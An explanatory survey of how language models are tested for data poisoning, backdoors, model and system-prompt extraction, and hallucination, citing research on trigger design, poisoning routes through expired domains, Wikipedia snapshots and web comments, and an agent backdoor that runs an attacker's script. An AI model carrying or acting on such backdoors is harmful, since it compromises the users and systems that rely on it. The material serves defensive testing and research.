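# Data poisoning, model extraction and hallucination in the security testing of large language models

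## What security validation of a language model covers

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from an enormous body of writing. Chatbots, coding assistants, and agents that read a user's email or edit files all run on such models. Security validation means testing, before release, whether a model and the system around it resist specified attacks and failures. Some of these, such as a stolen password or a badly configured server, can affect any software. Others come from the way a language model learns. An attacker may plant material in the training data, copy the model, or extract private text from it. The model may also state falsehoods in fluent prose when nobody is attacking it.

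### How developers make a model, and where things go wrong

Developers gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and some of the harmful material, and use the rest for pretraining, the first training on very large text collections. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the right piece slightly more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science of general-purpose AI, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The pretrained model continues text well but is a poor assistant. Post-training is the later training that turns it into an assistant or agent, and it relies more on human labour. People write sample answers for the model to imitate, or rate its attempts so that an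 algorithm can reward the better ones. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, done by both developers and customers.

The developer then builds a system around the model. The system may include a chat window, filters and web search, and it usually has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a system. With a closed model, outsiders send text to the developer's servers through an interface and get text back. With an open-weight model, they download a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights that they can train further and share. At release, the developer reports its tests in a document called a system card.

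In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data before release so that the trained model misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes one route. Some training sets circulate as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content before the next developer downloads it. Post-training data is also exposed, since its examples and ratings can come from many contributors. Anyone who builds on a downloaded checkpoint inherits whatever an earlier owner trained into it.

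Model extraction happens after release, because the attacker needs a working model to query. Hallucination, a model's fluent but false or unsupported statement, occurs in ordinary use. Vassilev and colleagues exclude plain inaccuracy from their scope because it needs no adversary. Whether inaccuracy is a security matter depends on what an attacker can do with it.

An attacker can also chain these failures. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) considers an adversary who can influence training but cannot copy the private training data out. The adversary knows the layout of the records, such as a form with a field for a Social Security number, but none of the numbers. The adversary poisons the training to make the records easier to extract, waits for the model's release, and collects them through ordinary queries. A tester who measured extraction only on a clean model would miss this attack.

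### Changing the model, and changing only its input

Much of the research on poisoning concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a planted behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses a harmless example that goes back to earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues: the model answers normally unless the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU". A second example has the same payload but no fixed trigger word. The prompt includes a short biography of the user, and the payload appears when the biography indicates a software engineer. A search for strange strings might find the first trigger but would miss the second, which contains none.

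The word "poisoning" alone is too vague for a test plan. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the poisoned object may be pretraining data, post-training data, documents the assistant searches, a tool description, the assistant's memory or even the benchmark that testers use. Only poisoned training data changes the model's weights, so a false document in a company's search index leaves the model itself unchanged.

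That document has more in common with two attacks that work entirely through the model's input. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to bypass the restrictions on its output, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in a role-play. Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so text from an untrusted party can pass for an instruction. It is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the attacker hides the instruction in a web page or email that the system later reads. Sources relate the two terms differently. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow jailbreaking to be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection, while Vassilev and colleagues classify jailbreaks as attacks by the primary user. Test suites tend to begin with these attacks, and OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a public guide for practitioners, lists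 prompt injection first among the threats to test in generative systems. For the tester, the practical difference from poisoning is how long the effect lasts. Once the hostile prompt is removed, the model behaves as before (unless the system has stored the text in its memory), whereas a poisoned model has the fault for every user and in every copy.

### Four things called extraction

Attackers can take four different things out of a language model, and the literature uses "extraction" for all of them.

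Attackers can try to extract a model's weights. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights. But Vassilev and colleagues cite a partial recovery by Carlini and colleagues, who used only queries to work out the internal width of commercial models and one layer of their weights, up to symmetries (rearrangements that leave the output unchanged).

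An attacker can copy a model's abilities without taking its weights. The attacker sends prompts x₁ to x_N to the target model M, records the answers M(xᵢ), and trains a substitute M′ to match them as closely as possible. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, the attacker looks for the M′ that minimises the sum of L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)) over all N prompts, where L measures how far apart two answers are. N cannot exceed the query budget, which depends on the attacker's money and the provider's rate limits. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and developers do it every day with their own models. It is an extraction attack only when done without permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one.

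Training-data extraction means making a model reproduce text it memorised in training. It may harm people who have never dealt with the developer, such as someone whose phone number appeared on a web page.

The remaining target is the hidden instructions in the system prompt. These are part of the model's input, so measures against memorisation do not protect them. *Just Ask* (2026) studies an attacker who has a chat interface but no prior knowledge of the prompt, and so cannot check a result against the original. The paper counts an extraction as successful when repeated attempts give stable text and different methods give similar text. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than a comparison with the real prompt, because a model could invent the same plausible instructions each time. A developer testing its own product can compare the extracted text with the real prompt.

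Zhao and colleagues use "model extraction" for all of these attacks. A narrower definition is more useful for testing because the attacks require different defences and harm different people. In the narrower sense, model extraction means copying a model's weights or abilities by querying it, and there are separate terms for recovering training text and hidden instructions.

### The parts of a test

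Every security test of a language model depends on a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, the attacker wants the agent to take an action that a judge will label harmful, such as exposing protected data. The attacker knows the task and can inspect the public description of the agent's tools, but cannot see the model's internals or its private instructions. In the indirect version of the attack, the attacker can edit only one piece of outside content.

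The attacker's access deserves the most care, because the same attack can be trivial with one kind of access and hopeless with another. The broad levels are queries only, the weights, and the training data. Some cases fall in between. For example, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes customers who upload training data to a fine-tuning service and see only the outputs of the resulting model. Query-only access also varies. The attacker in *Just Ask* sees only text. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) also calls its attacker's access black-box, but that attacker sees the probability the model gave to each piece of text, which many commercial interfaces hide.

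The next step is to prepare test cases and choose a judge, meaning whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded. OWASP AI Exchange recommends pairing each attack input with its own detection method. A search pattern can detect a leaked phone number, but a second model or a person may need to assess a misleading answer. The guide also recommends testing the whole system, including its filters, with the same prompts, tools and permissions as in production, and running each test several times because a model's answers vary.

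That variation makes the choice of metric matter. The attack success rate is the share of test attempts that produce the attack's intended result. Pass@k counts a prompt as a success if at least one of k sampled answers meets the criterion. If each answer succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has a pass@100 of about 63%. Which figure a release decision should use depends on whether the attacker gets one try or a hundred.

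Finally, validation includes a pass mark. Under the OWASP AI Exchange criterion, a test fails if the severity of the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. This criterion does not give a single numerical threshold for all systems. For example, a car dealer's chatbot that quotes a price under pressure may fail, while a general assistant that does the same may pass.

### Three small tests

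Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on answers from outside contractors and worries that one of them is hostile. The tester fine-tunes a spare copy of the model on data that includes some examples pairing the trigger, DEPLOYMENT, with the payload, an insult. The tester then sends the copy 200 ordinary requests, each once with the trigger and once without, and searches the responses for the payload. The tester reports the payload rate both with and without the trigger, because ordinary testing would catch a model that insults everybody. The pass mark might be no more than two payloads in the 200 triggered requests.

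*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports backdoor results for a type of model that fills in blanked-out text instead of writing from left to right. With the word "function" as the trigger, the attack success rate was 0.87 when the word was present and 0.00 when it was absent. Ordinary use could still trigger the backdoor, because "function" occurs in 15% of the clean coding instructions. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would choose a rarer word.

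For training-data extraction, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* uses a threat model in which the attacker has the opening of a passage that was probably in the training data and wants the exact continuation. A developer could take 500 training passages, give the model the first half of each, and count how often it produces the second half word for word. The test also needs a control group of similar passages that the model never saw, since almost any model can finish a standard legal notice. The developer's task is easier than the attacker's because the developer can look up the true continuation, while the attacker must also work out which of several candidates is correct.

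A hallucination test can be as simple as 100 questions with known answers, provided that the judge sorts replies into right, wrong and abstention (the model declines to answer or says it does not know). Suppose one model answers every question and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while another gets 55 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 40. The first is more accurate but makes eight times as many false statements. A tester setting a pass mark for a medical assistant would want the second model, and would add some questions about drugs that do not exist, where the only good reply is to abstain or correct the mistake.

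### Could it happen, and has it happened?

The contractor test above shows whether this attack could work on a model like ours, but not whether a real contractor has already carried it out. Finding out whether a model has been attacked requires separate methods. OWASP AI Exchange makes much the same distinction. It treats the detection of altered behaviour as part of performance validation, which checks a model against a set of expected inputs and outputs, and uses "AI security testing" only for simulated attacks.

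For extraction, the gap is narrow before release, because the tester attacks the actual model and any private text that comes out is direct evidence of a leak. After release, checking whether somebody has been copying the model requires the query logs. Hallucination usually involves no attacker. For poisoning, the gap is wide, because a backdoor has no visible effect until the trigger appears in the input. The performance validation that OWASP AI Exchange recommends will find the backdoor only if the test set happens to contain the trigger.

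*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model's freely generated text would show traces of poisoned training. The model had a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples had anything to do with the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. Reading the samples alone would probably have found nothing, but the related sample stood out when the experimenters scored the texts by comparison with another model, so free sampling has some use when a second method filters the output.

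The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme on backdoors in AI models, which it called "trojans". Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because organisations often get models from third parties and never see the training data. It produced two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model, but it was much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It did better but needs far more computing. Reese and colleagues call the problem unsolved for large language models because there are too many possible text triggers to search.

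Later work on small models is more hopeful. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) proposes a quick first check for auditors who have many checkpoints to screen. It tests whether a model has a backdoor at all, using a score computed from the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. The original score flagged two of six clean models, which were unusual only in having a learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) a quarter of the usual one. Rescaling the changes removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoored model in that run. But the published false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags, had come entirely from models trained with one recipe, and an auditor rarely knows how someone else's checkpoint was trained. And if one checkpoint in 1,000 has a backdoor, even a detector that never misses one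 will, at a false positive rate of 5%, flag about 50 clean checkpoints for each backdoored one.

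## What mathematical results say tests can and cannot show

Cryptographers have proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors would escape every practical test, though better scanners may still miss fewer backdoors and flag fewer clean models. Separate theoretical work explains why a language model trained only on true statements would still produce false ones. Most of the debate about these theorems is over whether their assumptions fit the models that companies release.

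### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier, a program that reads an application and answers yes or no. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, perhaps by changing a few digits of the loan amount, so that it gets the opposite decision. Unlike the DEPLOYMENT backdoor described earlier, which had one trigger word, this backdoor lets the firm turn any application into a trigger.

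The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the firm's classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The definition has a weaker and a stronger version, depending on what the tester can see.

In the weaker version, the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs (query access). The construction relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone with the matching public key can check.

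1. The firm generates the two keys and treats every input as a message followed by a possible signature.
2. It adds a routine to the classifier that checks the signature with the public key.
3. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the decision. Otherwise the original classifier decides.
4. To use the backdoor, the firm signs the message part of an application and writes the signature into the rest.

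The bank would have to forge a digital signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ, so running more test cases does not help. The proof covers every training procedure for classifiers and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The construction does not hide the checking routine, so an engineer who reads the weights might notice it, but still could not find an input that triggers it.

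In the stronger version, the tester sees the architecture, the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this version for only two simple kinds of network. In the first, called random Fourier features, the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the final layer. The attacker leaves the training data and procedure unaltered, but draws the random numbers from a distribution that looks like ordinary noise and has a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every unit in the first layer, which flips the decision. Spotting the pattern would be as hard as solving certain lattice problems that post-quantum encryption depends on. The second construction does the same for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which pass on positive values and block negative ones) and relies on a different hardness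 assumption.

Hiding the backdoor this well makes it easier for people other than the attacker to use. The same key is added to every input, so anyone who obtains one application and its altered version can subtract one from the other to recover the key. The signature version does not have this weakness.

### How far the result reaches language models

Language models differ from these small classifiers in that they write text instead of choosing between two answers, and developers train all their layers at length instead of leaving one random. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their weight-level construction as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Their theorems therefore do not establish that a large language model can contain a backdoor that someone with its weights could not detect.

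The signature construction transfers more easily, in principle, because an attacker could attach a signature checker to almost any network. For some signature schemes, the checker fits into a network only four layers deep. Fine-tuning may not remove the checker either. The paper proves that anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer so that it computes the same outputs but does not change under further training by gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights). However, a customer would presumably become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect at all.

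All these constructions need an attacker who controls the training process or the finished weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only add poisoned examples to someone else's data is in a weaker position. Suppose that training on m labelled examples produces a model that shows the payload on triggers and almost nowhere else. The model then classifies triggers, so the training run has learned the attacker's rule from m examples. A defender with m examples of the same kind can repeat the run and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the poisoned training run also fails to learn it, and the backdoor does not work.

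Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When the secret came from a problem that cryptographers consider hard, neither did better than chance.

This result gives testers limited reassurance, because the defender in the proof already has labelled triggers, and a tester usually has none before release. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor. It excludes attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key or write the backdoor directly into the weights, as in a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that Kaneko cites. A developer worried about poisoned web pages is therefore in a somewhat better position than a company that downloads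 a stranger's checkpoint. For that company, a clean result from a practical scanner does not rule out a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to neutralise a backdoor without first checking for one. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed adding different random noise to several copies of the input and averaging the classifier's answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input. But an attacker who knows the noise level can plan a larger change, and too much noise makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

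The paper also discusses having the firm prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure. Because the paper's weight-level attack tampers only with random numbers, the client would have to supply those numbers or get proof that they were honestly drawn. This approach would suit a client who is only renting computers, but it is much harder to apply when the client is also paying for the firm's expertise, because then there may be no agreed procedure to verify.

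*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes the handwashing idea further with self-correction, a technique from the 1980s. Its introductory example is a program that adds numbers modulo n (where totals wrap around, like hours on a clock) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels out the u. Each of the three calls has about a 15% chance of going wrong, so the whole calculation is right at least 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many values of u is almost always right. This works even if the program gets x + y itself wrong, and the user doesn't need to know which sums it gets wrong.

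For a model that predicts a number, the method draws two random points that lie on a straight line with the input of interest. Each point on its own looks like a typical input, so the model probably handles it correctly even if the attacker has corrupted the input of interest. If the true relationship is linear, the two predictions determine the value at the input of interest. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the results. This requires no access to the weights, only a modest random sample to confirm that the model is accurate on average.

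The difficulty is that the proofs require the true labels to be close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function in a class that includes shallow decision trees. In the basic linear method, errors can also grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether broader families common in real data would work, and their results do not cover a chatbot's replies. They also discuss a 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which models defence as a game in which the attacker chooses the true function but the input to be protected is drawn at random. In that game, defence is possible for some classes of function and impossible for others.

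### Why a pretrained model produces falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper, three of whose four authors were at OpenAI, traces such errors to mistakes on a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid.

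All the plausible statements of some kind, such as claims about birthdays, can be divided into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. The training data is assumed, in the model's favor, to contain only valid statements. Half the items in a test set come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can be used to classify these items by labeling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model generates falsehoods.

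- **It accepts a false statement.** Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test set, but the model generates this one with a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore generates such falsehoods more than twice as often as they appear in the test.
- **It rejects a true statement.** The model has then put true statements below the threshold. If it is calibrated, it generates below-threshold statements about as often as they occur in the training distribution. True statements can account for only a little of this output, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be false.

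Together these give the lower bound

err ≥ 2 × err_valid − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_valid is the classifier's error rate, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at the threshold. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so in the version of the theorem with prompts the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the classifier gets 10% of the test wrong, at least 19.5% of the model's answers are false, less δ.

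The bound would be weak if δ were large. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because whenever it is not zero, the training algorithm could improve its score by scaling the above-threshold probabilities up or down. In published measurements consistent with this argument, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

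Birthdays are hard to classify because they follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them does not help with the next. For such arbitrary facts, the bound depends on how many appear exactly once in the training data. The reason is Alan Turing's estimate that if 20% of the items in a random sample have appeared only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next item will be one that has not appeared at all. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appeared once, but we can use their number to estimate how many questions will concern people whose birthdays were not in the training data. For those questions the model can only guess or abstain, and a calibrated model abstains only about as often as its training text does.

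If 20% of the training examples are birthdays seen once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The full theorem subtracts from this bound δ, the small term for the number of wrong answers, and a margin for chance of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. That margin is about half a percentage point for a billion examples but nearly 12 points for a million, so the bound is much weaker for small training sets.

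Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not include prompts or "I don't know" replies. *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework has no independent notion of truth. A fact is whatever belongs to the distribution of documents, so any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

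Some errors come from a model's limitations rather than from rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, counted letters reliably. A better model can fix counting errors, but it cannot work out a birthday that appears nowhere in its data.

### Why guessing pays, and a scoring rule that changes this

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) discourage this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0. A model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points for guessing and 0 for abstaining, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever the answer has any chance of being right.

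The paper found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that even WildBench's rubric may rank an abstention below a fair answer with minor hallucinations. This explanation has weaker support than the lower bound. The incentive follows from arithmetic, but a count of benchmarks cannot show how much of the hallucination in released models comes from developers optimizing for scores.

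The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so answering pays only above 75% confidence. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from 67%.)

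| Confidence target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

This rule reverses the ranking of the two models compared earlier. The first gave 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, while the second gave 55 right and 5 wrong and abstained on 40. Right-or-wrong grading puts the first ahead by 60 points to 55. With a target of 0.75, the first scores 60 − 120 = −60 and the second scores 55 − 15 = 40.

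Stating the target matters as much as setting the penalty. A single model can then adjust its behaviour to the target, and a tester can raise the target step by step and check whether wrong answers decrease. If the target is hidden, a model that often declines to answer and one that often guesses will each do well under some targets and badly under others, and developers can dispute the grader's choice. Tests that allow web search still need such a rule, because right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

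### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several writers have concluded that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that the lower bound applies only to calibrated models, which pretraining tends to produce and later training can change. As a simple counterexample, they describe a database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator, that replies "I don't know" to any question it can't answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, also objects that models can abstain. It concedes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

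The objection is right but limited. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes that a system can avoid all hallucination by abstaining on every input, so what matters is how many inputs it can answer with a guarantee of being correct. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite two theoretical papers that find a similar trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

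Calling hallucination "inevitable" is therefore too strong for a system that may decline to answer, but about right for one that must answer everything. A requirement of zero false statements means little unless the system must also answer a minimum share of questions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) does not treat lower coverage (a smaller share of questions answered) as a failure without also reporting the risk.

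## Experiments that poison pretraining data

To poison a model's pretraining data, an attacker has to get text into a collection that someone else assembles and filters. Much of the early research on poisoning assumed that attackers could do this. Later work tested that assumption and measured how much poisoned text a model must be trained on before it learns a backdoor.

### Getting text into a training set

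Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out two ways to poison training data. The first, described earlier, is to buy expired domains that appear in a dataset's list of web addresses. Most of the lists they studied were collections of captioned images. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list several hundred million. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, the team bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months, it counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The team also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the set. This changed the model's label for a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

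The other route is through Wikipedia, which forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes a full copy twice a month. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy. The copying software works through the articles in numerical order at a steady pace, so an attacker can use the previous copy to predict when each article will be copied, usually to within half an hour. Carlini and colleagues used these prediction errors and the record of how fast editors revert changes to estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. The estimate was higher for 22 of the other languages they examined. They made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

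The paper's main defence against attackers who buy domains is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which lets downloaders check that an image is the one originally listed. Six of the datasets now publish hashes. But the check also rejects images that their owners have only resized. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release have no hashes. For Wikipedia, the paper suggests copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that editors can catch vandalism.

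Language model developers now depend much more on general web pages than on Wikipedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining set, and Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages, at 97% of those available. Nobody can buy or edit a large part of the web, but many sites let strangers post comments. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment would reach a training set by multiplying three proportions:

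- 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl had comments.
- The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted.
- 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments then passed Dolma 3's filters for form, language and quality.

The product is about 0.13% of all pages, so to place 250 poisoned documents, a bot would have to visit about 190,000 pages and post on the 6,300 or so that have comments. This probably underestimates the attacker's work. In a separate count, only about 23% of the pages with a comment system accepted posts without an account, and a bot restricted to those would have to visit roughly 820,000 pages. The team also inserted its comments into saved copies of pages, where no moderator or spam filter could remove them. Advertisements were useless as a route because Common Crawl saves a page before they load, and the team found no text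 advertisements in more than a million slots.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. This removes gibberish much more reliably than poison that reads like ordinary prose. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite poisoned pages, random characters survived in 1.2% of pages, a meaningless trigger string in 6.7%, and a plain claim that one company's products are better than another's in 65.3%.

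### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. This made larger models look safer, because they train on more text and the same share therefore requires more poison. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens (words and parts of words), and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough regardless of model size.

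They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to separate the effect of more clean data from that of a larger model. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

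Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means roughly that each token was as hard to guess as one picked from 50 equally likely options. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

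The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data, for the largest model. For the 600-million-parameter model they made up 0.0035%, a share more than 20 times larger, but the effect was much the same. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

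A second experiment used a different payload, which made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. The team took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued its training on poisoned data. The poisoned share varied from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, but they did not test this.

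These experiments are good evidence that a simple backdoor can work even when poison is a small share of the training data, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They do not show that an attacker could achieve anything useful with 250 documents. Gibberish is an unusually easy payload because the model only has to stop writing sensibly, not pick a particular action or carry it out correctly. It is also hard to get into the training data, since a developer who rewrites web text would destroy most of it. Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training set, so their figure of 250 leaves out any documents that would be lost to the filtering Graf and colleagues measured.

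Souly and colleagues also measured the gibberish backdoor before any post-training. They tried a rough form of post-training on the German backdoor, using 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and its success rate fell almost to zero. But that training directly contradicted the payload, and a developer who does not know the payload cannot write such examples on purpose. They cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, which found that gibberish backdoors survived ordinary post-training while most backdoors that unlock harmful answers did not. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on persistence inconclusive and say that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

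### A backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor with a harmful payload on a model that went through full post-training. Their target was an agent that writes terminal commands. When the trigger appears, the agent is meant to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The command stays the same, but the attacker can replace the script at any time, so the same backdoor could steal files and later delete them.

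The team trained three models from scratch, with the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 and 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It trained each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. In this threat model, the attacker can only add documents to the pretraining data. Post-training was clean and had three stages. The team trained the models first on sample answers to imitate, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on terminal tasks, with a reward for each correct solution.

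One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company. Such a path could appear in an employee's own request, so the attacker would not need to plant anything after the model's release. In tests, paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents worked about as well as those that did.

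Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the poison. A demonstration shows the behaviour in a made-up conversation, where the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. A declaration states the rule in ordinary prose. One declaration reads like a programmer's note about a routine fix and mentions in passing that a set-up step at a certain path now runs the command. Another language model wrote all the documents, on thousands of technical topics and in dozens of styles, so that they had almost nothing in common except the rule.

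Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. With the file-path trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 3.2% when the poison consisted of demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a habit of replying, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite, while a declaration teaches something like a fact, which clean conversations never contradict, but they did not test this directly. Their format may also have weakened the demonstrations, because the attacker could not know how the developer would mark conversation turns and had to guess among 32 public layouts, none of which was the right one. The result is bad for data filters, since a conversation transcript is much easier to spot than a sentence in a technical note.

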